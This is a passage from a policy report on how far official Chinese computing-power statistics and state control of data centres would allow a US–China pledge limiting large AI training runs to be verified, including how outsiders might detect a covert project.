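3. A customer asks for computing time, and the scheduler finds suitable machines. Officials could see who wants 10,000 chips for a month.
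4. The system counts the hours each chip works, so that it can bill the customer. Officials could set an alarm for anyone who passes a certain total.
5. If the alarm goes off, officials could cancel the job, block the customer's account or tell the operator to disconnect the machines.

The fourth step is the most useful for a pledge. With an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, the imaginary ceiling of 10^25 calculations takes

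10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

The number of chip-hours is the same whether the customer uses 10,000 chips for a month or 1,000 chips for most of a year. A customer could split the work among several accounts, but the chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, and the operator might notice the traffic. The operator still couldn't tell from the scheduler whether the customer was training a model or simulating the weather.

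Officials can now count most of China's AI compute but can assign jobs on only about 6% of it. The screen at Pengcheng Laboratory shows how much AI compute each region has, according to Digital China Summit (2026). In March it covered 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of the national total. CCPIT, a trade-promotion body, reports that the national platform could schedule work on just 110 EFLOPS.

Coverage may also be getting worse. By July the platform covered 1,450 of 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59%, according to *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, a brief summary of the National Data Administration's figures. The national total had grown by about 570 EFLOPS since March, but the monitored part had grown by only 80. New data centres may take a few months to join, but a regulator would most want to know about new clusters.

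Better software won't close a bigger gap in MIIT's plan, which covers only "public" compute, meaning machines that their owners offer to customers. ByteDance has no reason to offer its main training cluster to outsiders, so its largest runs could stay outside the system even after all 31 provinces have joined.

### State ownership as a chokepoint

State companies would be easy to instruct. The Party chooses the heads of all three telecom companies and has treated these executives as interchangeable. In August 2015 it replaced all three on the same day, and the chairmen of China Telecom and China Unicom swapped jobs. Few people run the national supercomputing centres. Lu Yutong, who led the design of China's fastest supercomputer, directs the centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

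These companies also invest where Beijing wants them to. In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, head of the agency that supervises central state-owned companies, told those companies to become key providers of AI computing (Ren, 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*). China Unicom is cutting its total investment this year by nearly 8% but putting more than 35% of it into computing. It also has a commercial reason to invest in computing, since its AI revenue grew by 147%.

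Five of the eight main developers have their own clusters, and start-ups that rent, such as Moonshot, can choose among providers. Beijing therefore cannot enforce a ceiling just by instructing the state companies, as it could if the leading laboratories depended on their machines. CAICT lists six main cloud companies: the three state telecom companies, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A customer refused by the state companies could go to Alibaba unless a regulator gave Alibaba the same order, in which case state ownership would add little to Beijing's control.

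Smuggled chips are another problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s (though it could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China by the end of 2025, making up roughly a third of the country's compute. Owners of these chips have good reason to keep them off a national register, since American investigators might obtain it.

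State ownership of telecom companies and computing centres would help most in enforcing a pledge on universities and small companies that can't afford their own clusters. These groups matter little for a pledge now, but they would matter more if better algorithms let them build advanced models.

### State ownership as a hiding place

A secret project would need only a small part of the state's compute, so nobody could find it by looking for a gap in the statistics. A cluster of 10,000 H100 equivalents provides about 10 EFLOPS, less than 4% of what the telecom companies report and under 0.5% of the national total.

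The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin shows why a state centre would make good cover for secret AI training. It has more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, according to Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, so a large job from an undisclosed customer would be normal there. Scientists use such centres to forecast the weather, design aircraft and screen drugs, and some of these jobs now include AI training. A foreign inspector who found the machines at full load would therefore learn very little about whether a lab was breaking its pledge.

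State centres also don't have to tell the public much. The telecom companies are publicly traded, so they publish accounts and capacity totals, but not customer lists. The supercomputing centres have no shareholders to inform.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, a former fellow at the Washington think tank, predicts that Beijing will concentrate enough chips to keep at least one Chinese laboratory close to the Americans. Harithas also expects Beijing to conceal its progress, so that the United States might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late. He reaches these conclusions by imagining himself as a Chinese planner. His account of what Beijing could gain is sensible, but he offers no evidence that Beijing has adopted the plan.

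A reported breach at the Tianjin centre suggests that secrets may also be hard to keep at state computing centres. In February 2026 someone using an anonymous account began selling data that they said came from the centre. The hacker claimed to have got in through a compromised remote-access connection and copied more than 10 petabytes over about six months. The samples included documents marked "secret" and drawings of missiles. CNN couldn't verify where the data came from, but several experts who examined the samples thought they were genuine. If they were right, a hacker had access to military work at a leading state centre for months before anyone stopped it, and a foreign intelligence agency could probably do the same. However, officials would presumably keep a forbidden AI project on machines with no outside connection.

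### The supercomputers China left off the list

China has already kept large state computers out of public view. The Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, comes out every June and November. Operators take part voluntarily by running a standard test called Linpack, which solves an enormous set of equations, and submitting the result. Linpack uses a higher precision than AI training does, so one EFLOPS on this test represents much more computing power than one EFLOPS in China's official AI totals. Specialists call a computer that reaches one EFLOPS on Linpack "exascale".

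Chinese machines led the list for much of the 2010s. In 2019 China provisionally entered two new machines, with about 0.26 and 0.32 EFLOPS, but withdrew them before publication, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. Either would have beaten the American machine then in first place.

In March 2021 two Chinese supercomputers, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, passed one EFLOPS, which no computer on the TOP500 list had done. The following month the US government restricted exports to the centres and chip designers behind them. Neither machine appeared on the list that year. Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, that they weren't permitted to submit them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. The machines seem to have been withheld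 to avoid attracting more American sanctions.

The secret began to leak almost at once. In April 2021 someone at a well-known Chinese centre, unhappy that so much engineering work would get no recognition abroad, told the trade publication The Next Platform about the results. The journalists could not confirm and publish the story until October. Meanwhile, Chinese scientists had submitted papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in scientific computing, and had to describe what the Sunway machine could do.

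In November David Kahaner, who runs a group that follows Asian technology, gave more detailed figures at a conference. He put OceanLight at 1.05 EFLOPS on Linpack and Tianhe-3 at 1.3, and said he had heard the Tianhe-3 figure only two days earlier. The first reports had put Tianhe-3 lower because its builders hadn't finished it. Kahaner also described a third machine, of about 2 EFLOPS, that China planned for Shenzhen.

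Outsiders still couldn't measure the machines. In 2022 Dongarra said that their performance "remains a mystery", according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. Even China's domestic ranking omitted them, Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* reported. Tom's Hardware says China stopped submitting to the Top500 around 2021, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says 2023. Perhaps the fastest machines disappeared from the list first and the smaller ones later.

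In June 2026, a machine in Shenzhen called LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place, with 2.198 EFLOPS, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Its speed and location match Kahaner's description from five years earlier, though its designers used a different chip. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research company, told Reuters that the speed didn't surprise him but that China's decision to submit the machine did. The submission may have been an exception, since TOP500 (2026) noted in November that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

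LineShine isn't fully open either. It first appeared in a research paper, and Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that its full size is "a bit mysterious". Tom's Hardware reports 20,480 nodes, the units that make up a supercomputer, while Lockwood reports 23,552. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives a figure between the two and couldn't name the company that made the processors.

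Two machines that cost billions of dollars, with teams that could number over a thousand people, stayed secret for less than a year, which is a good sign for enforcing a restraint pledge. But the people involved wanted recognition, and officials let them publish. In The Next Platform's view, China had partly meant the news to get out. Engineers on a forbidden AI project couldn't compete for a prize and would fear a long prison sentence.

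The delay also matters because it is long enough for a large training run to finish. In 2022 a team led by Tsinghua University researchers reported a test that trained an AI model on the new Sunway machine at just over 1 EFLOPS. At that speed, a run of 10^25 calculations takes about 116 days. The Next Platform reported on the machine seven months after the first exascale results, so a run that began in March 2021 could have ended long before the public knew the machine existed.

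### Whether a state centre could train an advanced model

The telecom companies already train models. China Telecom's AI institute reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 115 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It used only Chinese hardware. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per parameter for each token, which gives

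6 × 115 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 calculations.

That is about 70% of the imaginary ceiling, so a state company came fairly close without trying to hide it. China Telecom now says it is working on models with "ultra-large parameter counts". China Mobile's Jiutian model is much smaller, at 35 billion parameters, and the company advertises its rank among lightweight models. Neither company has a model as well known as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's. In early 2025, all three telecom companies rushed to offer DeepSeek's models to their customers.

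The state probably has fewer spare machines now than reports of empty data centres suggest. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of newly built AI capacity was idle. Many investors had built centres for subsidies or prestige, without knowing who would use them. But China Telecom's revenue from AI computing rose by 95% in the first half of 2026, and the Italian Trade Agency, relaying a Xinhua report, describes a city where utilisation rose above 85% after 700 million yuan in subsidies.

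Idle machines are also hard to combine. The national platform monitors 1,129 facilities, which average about 1,200 H100e each. A facility of that size would need eight months to reach 10^25 calculations. Several could work together in theory, and Harithas mentions reports that Chinese developers have trained models across separate data centres. But chips in one training run have to share their results repeatedly, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building.

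Mixing chips from different manufacturers causes more trouble. CAICT names this as one of the main problems with China's AI computing, because moving a model from one manufacturer's chips to another's can mean rewriting a lot of code. If one run uses chips of different speeds, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Few Chinese companies other than Baidu and Huawei have the engineers to make such systems work well, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei*. China Telecom's scheduling platform supports more than 20 types of chip, but this mainly lets it send different jobs to different machines, which is much easier than pooling them all for one model.

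A cheater could avoid these problems by using one large site with one kind of chip. Huawei showed that this works in 2025 by training a model with 135 billion parameters on about 8,000 of its own Ascend chips. By the same rule of thumb, the training took slightly more than 10^25 calculations. China Mobile has several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. The supercomputing network's site has 60,000 chips, but its operators haven't named the type. If they are as fast as the common Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's estimates, the site has 10,000 to 20,000 H100e and could reach the ceiling in two to four weeks, provided all the chips can work on one job.

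Even LineShine might do it. Experts have rightly said that it is no match for the best AI clusters. It came only fourth on a test that resembles AI work, and Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that it wouldn't make the top five if the big American cloud companies entered their machines. But its theoretical speed at FP16 is 11 EFLOPS. At 40% of that, it would need

10^25 ÷ (11 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 million seconds,

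or 26 days. The 40% is a guess, and nobody has published a large language model trained on LineShine. It would also use about 42 megawatts, three times as much as H100s of the same speed.

State centres could therefore break a ceiling of 10^25, but they would struggle to match the most powerful American models. Harithas wrote that the leading American training runs were already using about 100,000 advanced chips and that the laboratories were planning for 300,000 to 500,000. A state centre would also need people who know how to train such models. Most of them work for private companies, though officials could borrow some. A centre could also take a model that DeepSeek or Alibaba has already published and train it further, which takes far less compute than starting from nothing and would fall outside a pledge that limited only new models.

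MIIT's plan for 2026–30 includes larger clusters, of 100,000 chips or more, and China Mobile intends to have one by 2028, according to the investor website Xueqiu. With Huawei's recent chips, a cluster that size would have the computing power of roughly 34,000 to 77,000 H100s and could reach 10^25 calculations in four to nine days. If Beijing ordered it, China Mobile's managers could refuse a forbidden job, or they could run one and finish it before a foreign inspector arrived.

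## How far official Chinese figures on computing power can be trusted

A restraint pledge would probably begin with each country declaring how much compute it has. China already publishes a national total every quarter. The latest was 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing power at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier (Zhou and Zhao 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). If China offered that number in a negotiation, the Americans would want to know how officials calculated it and whether China's other statistics give any reason to believe it.

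### How officials count compute

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines computing power as the ability of data-centre servers to process data. Its total combines general-purpose computing, supercomputing and intelligent computing. Intelligent computing, the part that matters for a pledge, comes from servers with graphics processors or other chips that speed up AI work, whether their owners use them to train new models or only to run finished ones.

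Most of the information comes from the companies that run the machines. They must register every centre with more than 100 standard 2.5-kilowatt racks on MIIT's China Computing Platform, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling, so the rule would cover a site with only about 190 of them.

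In April 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a more thorough census. Shanghai told companies to report how many chips they had at existing, unfinished and planned sites, and what share were Chinese. Companies had to submit two stamped paper copies and a USB stick, and normally couldn't change a figure afterwards. The city warned that it would trace errors to whoever made them.

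MIIT has since added automatic monitoring, according to Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). In September the ministry announced that coordinated monitoring now covers the whole country (China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026). It hasn't explained how many chips it monitors automatically and how many it still counts using forms.

MIIT's research academy, CAICT, has also made an estimate that doesn't depend on these forms. CAICT multiplies the number of servers sold in China in each of the past six years by the average speed of that year's servers, then adds up the results. The sales figures come mostly from market-research companies. For 2023 this gave 435 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds, compared with MIIT's 230, according to CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025).

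The gap is wider for intelligent computing alone. CAICT's figure for 2023 was 289 EFLOPS. The National Data Resource Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* gives the intelligent share of the official total that year as 30%, or about 69 EFLOPS, so the two official sources differ by a factor of four. CAICT includes machines in offices and small server rooms that MIIT's registration misses, as well as any that buyers have scrapped or never switched on. The two counts may also convert chip speeds differently.

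### How precision changes the number

A chip can calculate with longer or shorter numbers. FP32 uses 32 binary digits for each number and FP16 uses 16. Shorter numbers are less exact but much faster to process, and they are exact enough for AI training. Nvidia's A100, for instance, does 19.5 trillion calculations per second at ordinary FP32 and 312 trillion at FP16. The same set of A100s could therefore be reported as 1 EFLOPS at FP32 or 16 EFLOPS at FP16.

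Chinese officials have used both FP32 and FP16. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives a total of 280 EFLOPS at FP32 for the end of 2024, of which the survey group counted 90 EFLOPS as intelligent computing. Six months later, MIIT announced 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Zhou and Tang confirm that the current series uses FP16.

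Most of the apparent, almost ninefold rise in China's AI compute between the two figures, which are half a year apart, came from the change of precision, and perhaps some came from better coverage. The journalist Gu Yekai reported that the market-research company IDC and the server maker Inspur, which count at FP16, had already put the 2024 figure at 725 EFLOPS.

A pledge could avoid this problem by requiring each side to declare its chips by model and number. Chinese officials asked companies for chip counts in the 2025 census, so Beijing should already have much of that information.

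### The latest total in H100 equivalents

At FP16 an H100 does about 10^15 calculations per second, so the September total converts to

2,592 × 10^18 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 2.6 million H100e.

This assumes, among other things, that the September figure is measured at FP16, like the June one, and that nobody counted a machine twice. A company that leases out a cluster and the company that rents it might both report it.

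The biggest risk of overcounting probably comes from the chips' advertised speeds. Besides the H100's standard speed, Nvidia quotes one twice as high that applies only when software can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. If every operator reported that kind of figure, the true total would be only 1.3 million H100e.

Most independent estimates are for the end of 2025, when the official total was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is 1.59 million H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's estimate is 2.8 million H100e, or 1.8 million excluding compute abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The official total is 12% below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million and about 20% below the total implied by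 Epoch AI's estimate.

That is surprisingly close, given that ChinaTalk counted chips and didn't start from the official total, which a reader brought up in a comment. But ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for many of its chip counts, so the two estimates would share some errors. A second ChinaTalk analyst also arrived at 2.8 million, by working out how much compute Chinese AI services need, but admitted that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

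ChinaTalk's breakdown hints at whether the official total includes smuggled chips. It counts 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and 452,000 of smuggled chips. The first two categories add up to 1.36 million, about 230,000 less than the official total. If all these numbers were right, companies would have declared about half of the smuggled chips. But ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips is 194,000 to 1.3 million, so the official total might include nearly all of them or hardly any.

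The growth in the official series is also hard to explain by new chips alone. The table combines the totals above with the March figure from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The September 2025 entry is calculated from the 146% growth rate. The December figure comes from the National Data Administration and the others from MIIT.

| End of month | Total, EFLOPS | Rise in three months |
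|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| September 2025 | About 1,054 | 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |

The official total grew by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than all the Chinese-made AI chips in ChinaTalk's count, and legal imports were tiny for most of that time. Chinese factories may have sped up sharply, or smugglers may have brought in more chips. But MIIT was also extending its monitoring, and some of the growth probably came from older machines that it hadn't counted before. If the total rose by half in one quarter, as it did at the end of 2025, a partner in a restraint pledge would need to know whether China had added machines or had only started counting existing ones.

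### What economists have found in other Chinese statistics

China's official figures on computing power are too new to have much of a track record, but economists have spent decades testing its figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Local governments collect much of the GDP data, and their leaders' careers depend partly on growth, so the National Bureau of Statistics corrects the local numbers before publishing a national figure.

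*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song, 2019) tested whether the National Bureau of Statistics corrects enough for exaggeration in local figures. They re-estimated the output of industry, construction and trade from value-added tax records, which are harder to inflate because somebody has to pay the tax. They found that local exaggeration got worse after 2008 but the bureau's correction didn't grow to match. By their estimate, national growth in the years up to 2016 was nearly two percentage points a year lower than the official rate.

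Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP growth with satellite images of night-time lights. Growing economies get brighter, and local officials can't edit the images. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35%, so true growth of 6% would be reported as roughly 8%. This is an average, and China's error could be larger or smaller.

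Martínez also found that the overstatement appeared only after countries became too rich for cheap loans from the World Bank's fund for the poorest. Before that, a government that exaggerated its country's income risked losing those loans. Such regimes seem to report differently when their incentives change, and a restraint pledge would change the incentives for reporting compute.

Other economists are more positive. In *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2021), John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel compared Chinese data with other countries' records of their exports to China, which Beijing can't manipulate. Those exports should rise when China's economy speeds up. They found that Chinese statistics, especially an index of eight indicators other than GDP, had broadly become better guides to booms and slowdowns over time. But the GDP figures had been too smooth since 2013 and added little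 to what the other indicators showed.

These results are compatible. Fernald and his colleagues tested whether the ups and downs are real, and Chen and his colleagues tested whether the average is too high. Figures that are always too high by the same amount can still show changes accurately. But a pledge that sets a ceiling has to be checked against the level.

Official Chinese figures can also be too low, as they were for coal. In 2015 the statistics bureau raised its estimates of coal consumption back to 2000, after an economic census found coal use the bureau had missed, much of it at small companies. The increase for 2012 was about 600 million tonnes, or 17%. The provinces' figures had long added up to more than the national figure for both coal and GDP, but the national figure was the more accurate of the two only for GDP.

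### Exaggeration, smoothing and withheld data

Local exaggeration is the fault most likely to affect compute figures today. In January 2018 Inner Mongolia admitted that it had overstated its 2016 industrial output by about 40%. The region is now a national computing hub, and local officials have compute targets to meet too. China Daily (2026) reported that Guizhou had nearly tripled its compute to more than 150 EFLOPS in 2025 and was aiming for 190 in 2026. Chongqing's city government wants 100 EFLOPS of schedulable AI compute by 2027. MIIT's national target is 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030.

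A city short of its target could report the machines' advertised speeds, count machines that haven't arrived or keep reporting a centre that nobody uses. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) notes that the use of AI computing centres varies widely, and that those led by local governments or state investors especially need to deliver more. A declaration should still include idle centres, because they could be used to train a model at short notice, but not centres that exist only on paper.

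Central smoothing means that national statisticians make a series look steadier than the economy is. It makes a bad year look better and can make a very good year look worse. There's little sign of it in the compute totals, whose quarterly increases are quite uneven. If officials started smoothing them under a restraint pledge, they could hide a burst of building by spreading it over several quarters, even if the totals were eventually correct.

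Withheld data is a different problem from false data because outsiders have no figure to correct. In August 2023, China's statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment after the rate reached a record 21.3%. It resumed the following January with a new definition that excluded students, and the rate was 14.9%. China had stopped reporting its civil plutonium a few years earlier. Outsiders can see that a series has ended and may suspect bad news, but they can't tell how bad it is.

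Much of the detail about China's compute is missing because official rules restrict its disclosure. Shanghai's instructions for the 2025 census forbade companies to give or sell the data to any organisation or person. The Statistics Law also bars officials from disclosing survey data that would identify an individual respondent. These rules protect commercial secrets and, presumably, companies with smuggled chips. A pledge that required declarations for each site would need an exception to them.

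### How a ceiling would reverse the incentive

Cities and companies now mostly gain by reporting more compute, but a ceiling on compute would give them a reason to report less. Beijing would have the same reason if it wanted to cheat.

China's coal mines show how quickly this can happen. Starting in 1998, Beijing ordered tens of thousands of small mines to close. Official coal output fell from about 1.4 billion tonnes in 1996 to 1.0 billion in 2000. But many of the mines had kept working and stopped reporting, and local officials, who had strong reasons to exaggerate most other kinds of output, hid the coal. The statistics bureau later raised the figure for 2000 to about 1.3 billion tonnes.

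China's fishing statistics have overstated some catches and understated others. Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly (2001), in *Systematic Distortions in World Fisheries Catch Trends*, estimated from ocean conditions that China's reported catch in its own waters was nearly twice what was plausible, and blamed officials whose promotion depended on rising production. Pauly and other researchers later estimated that Chinese ships in distant waters, where other countries might object, caught about 12 times what China reported to the United Nations. Both estimates are rough, and Chinese officials disputed them, but each error is in the direction that would have benefited those reporting.

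This makes past errors a poor guide to future ones. Suppose a province has 100 EFLOPS and reports 120 today, but reports 80 after a ceiling comes into force. An analyst who divided the new figure by 1.2 to correct for the earlier overstatement would get 67, which is further from the true 100 than the reported 80.

China might also exaggerate its computing power one last time just before the pledge. If both countries agreed to freeze their compute at the level they declared, China could declare 3,000 EFLOPS when it had 2,600. It could then add 400 EFLOPS, or about 400,000 H100e, without exceeding the agreed limit. The United States would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

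Beijing might also pass on a false total in good faith if companies gave it false data. Under the Statistics Law, a company that does so can be fined at most 500,000 yuan, less than 3% of the recent grey-market price of one server with eight B300s. Such a fine would hardly deter a company hiding a forbidden cluster, so Beijing would have to set much higher penalties to prevent evasion.

### Which figures outsiders could check

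Chip imports are the easiest to check because the foreign seller's side of the trade is also recorded. Nvidia reports its sales to shareholders, and exporting countries keep customs records. Comparing importers' and exporters' records can even reveal smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Chinese figure was the more revealing one in this case, but Beijing could stop publishing it, so a pledge should require both sides to keep publishing their trade data.

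Domestic chip output is harder to check. Some Chinese chipmakers are listed companies with audited accounts, and foreign suppliers know how much chipmaking equipment they have sold to China. But Huawei, by far the largest chipmaker, isn't listed, and analysts have to infer its output. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership includes Huawei but none of the other Chinese makers, which account for about 200,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese-made chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million. As China replaces imports with its own chips, more of any total it declares will depend on these uncertain output figures.

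National electricity statistics wouldn't help much. If all 2.6 million H100e were real H100s running non-stop, they would use

2.6 million × 1.3 kW × 8,760 hours ≈ 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year,

or about 0.3% of China's consumption. Less efficient Chinese chips would use more, but the total would still disappear in the national figures. Records for single sites are much more useful, and officials have them. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections, for example, cover computing centres with more than 800 standard racks, enough for about 1,500 H100s. China would have to agree to share those records.

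Satellites can confirm that a declared building exists, but not what is in it. Zhou and Tang report that only 71.4% of the rack space in China's computing centres is filled, so an estimate of computing power based on floor area alone could be far too high.

| Declared figure | What outsiders could compare it with | What would still rest on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | Sellers' accounts and other countries' customs records | Smuggled and mislabelled chips |
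| Chinese chip output | Listed chipmakers' accounts, foreign sales of chipmaking equipment | Most of Huawei's output |
| Electricity at large sites | Grid records, if China shares them | What the electricity powers |
| Buildings | Satellite pictures and planning documents | How many racks are full, and of what |
| Compute rented abroad | Records of the foreign data centres | Customers behind shell companies |
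| Chips at each site | Nothing, without inspectors | Nearly everything |
| The army's compute | Very little | Nearly everything |

The last row is a serious gap. Shanghai sent its census instructions to telecom operators, cloud companies and data-centre companies, and MIIT has not said whether its total includes military machines. An army laboratory's computers could be missing from the national figures even if nobody falsified them.

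Checks on imports and production could expose a very large lie, such as declaring only half of China's real computing power. But a declaration could be accurate to within 1% and still leave out two secret clusters of 10,000 H100e each.

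## Whether a covert state project could be detected from outside

Some supporters of a restraint pledge think Beijing's intentions matter less than its chance of getting caught. A government that would like to cheat may still keep its promise if it expects outsiders to find out and punish it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) writes that perfect verification is impossible, so a pact should make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better strategy. Wagman used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, work that also involves detecting activity people try to hide.

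The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, based its latest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), on the same idea. In it, the United States and China jointly slow AI development under rules meant to work even if each side tries its hardest to cheat.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, responds to the claim that China always breaks its word. It argues that leaders who thought superintelligence might kill everyone would accept very intrusive inspections, and would spend billions on better ones if the first ones failed. So MIRI thinks the main question is whether inspections would work. But Chinese leaders haven't yet shown that much fear, and a government that signed for other reasons might refuse such intrusive inspections.

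### The layers of a verification system

Verification requires inspectors to confirm that declared data centres are being used as their government reports, and somebody to look for undeclared ones. A state that wanted to cheat would probably use an undeclared data centre.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, without asking anyone. It needs permission for on-site inspections, and it needs an agreement about hardware before it can rely on monitoring devices attached to the chips. Most proposals combine several layers:

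1. **Chip tracking.** Auditors follow chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. MIRI suggests putting cameras in the factories and checking that workers really destroy defective parts.
2. **Declared sites.** Each government lists its data centres and moves its AI chips into them. Any large cluster elsewhere is then a breach, whatever it is running.
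3. **Inspections.** Foreign inspectors count the chips at declared sites, check the monitoring equipment and visit suspicious buildings.
4. **Satellite and power data.** Analysts look for new substations, cooling equipment and waste heat.
5. **Intelligence.** Spies intercept messages, break into networks and recruit people who know about the project.
6. **Whistleblowers and interviews.** Engineers can report a breach confidentially, and inspectors can ask them in private what they are working on.

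Inspectors could also track the most important researchers. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If a group that size disappeared into a secret laboratory, its absence would be noticeable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

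A government could try to evade each layer. It could hold chips back before the first count, report working chips as broken, disguise a site, spread the chips over many small sites, or misreport what a declared site is doing. Evading one layer often increases the risk of detection by another. Spreading chips over 50 buildings makes each building less visible from above, but it requires more deliveries, technicians and local officials that could give the project away.

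### What outsiders already find

Chip smuggling offers a rough test of these methods, because smugglers have been hiding from the American government for years. According to Epoch AI, indictments and investigative reports point to diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That is about 45% of its median estimate for all smuggling into China, but only 19% of its high estimate. Evidence that a chip went missing also may not show where it is now.

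Much of the evidence comes from open records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. These sources point to purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the owners behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese army itself released over three years, and concludes that the army is acquiring advanced American chips.

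Outsiders would probably learn less about a covert project than these successes suggest. An army office publishes a tender because it wants bids from suppliers. Officials who had decided to break a pledge could choose a supplier privately, without publishing anything foreign researchers could download.

Intelligence agencies have found things that public records don't show. In February, Fortune (2026) described a news report in which a government official said the United States believed DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. American rules bar the sale of these chips to China, and officials weren't sure how DeepSeek had got them. If the account is right, the United States located a secret stock of chips without inspectors on the ground, but it also believed DeepSeek had already used the chips to train its V4 model.

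That would be too late for a pledge that bans certain training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model. A late discovery could still justify sanctions, and the fear of them might deter the next attempt.

### Which layers Party control weakens

Party control does the most damage where the evidence comes from people in China or from records that Chinese organisations keep.

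| Evidence | Who holds it | How much Party control weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of foreign chips | Foreign companies and customs offices | Very little |
| Output of Chinese chips | Huawei and its manufacturers | A lot, unless inspectors work in the factories |
| Satellite pictures of buildings and heat | Foreign governments and companies | Very little |
| Electricity and company records | The grid companies and the operators | A lot |
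| Intercepted messages and stolen files | Foreign intelligence agencies | Somewhat, if officials keep the project off networks |
| Whistleblowers and recruited sources | Engineers, officials and their families | A lot |
| Interviews | Staff whom inspectors ask to see | A lot |

Party control most clearly weakens detection by whistleblowers, since an engineer could go to prison under the secrecy laws for talking to a foreigner. Interviews guaranteed by a pledge have the same weakness, because an engineer who speaks to inspectors in private still has to live under the Party afterward. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but the inspectors hardly used it.

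Recruiting spies in China is also dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), a CIA-published article, warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate. It also expects AI to flood agencies with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more important. If so, Party control would be making human sources harder to recruit just as other countries came to need them more.

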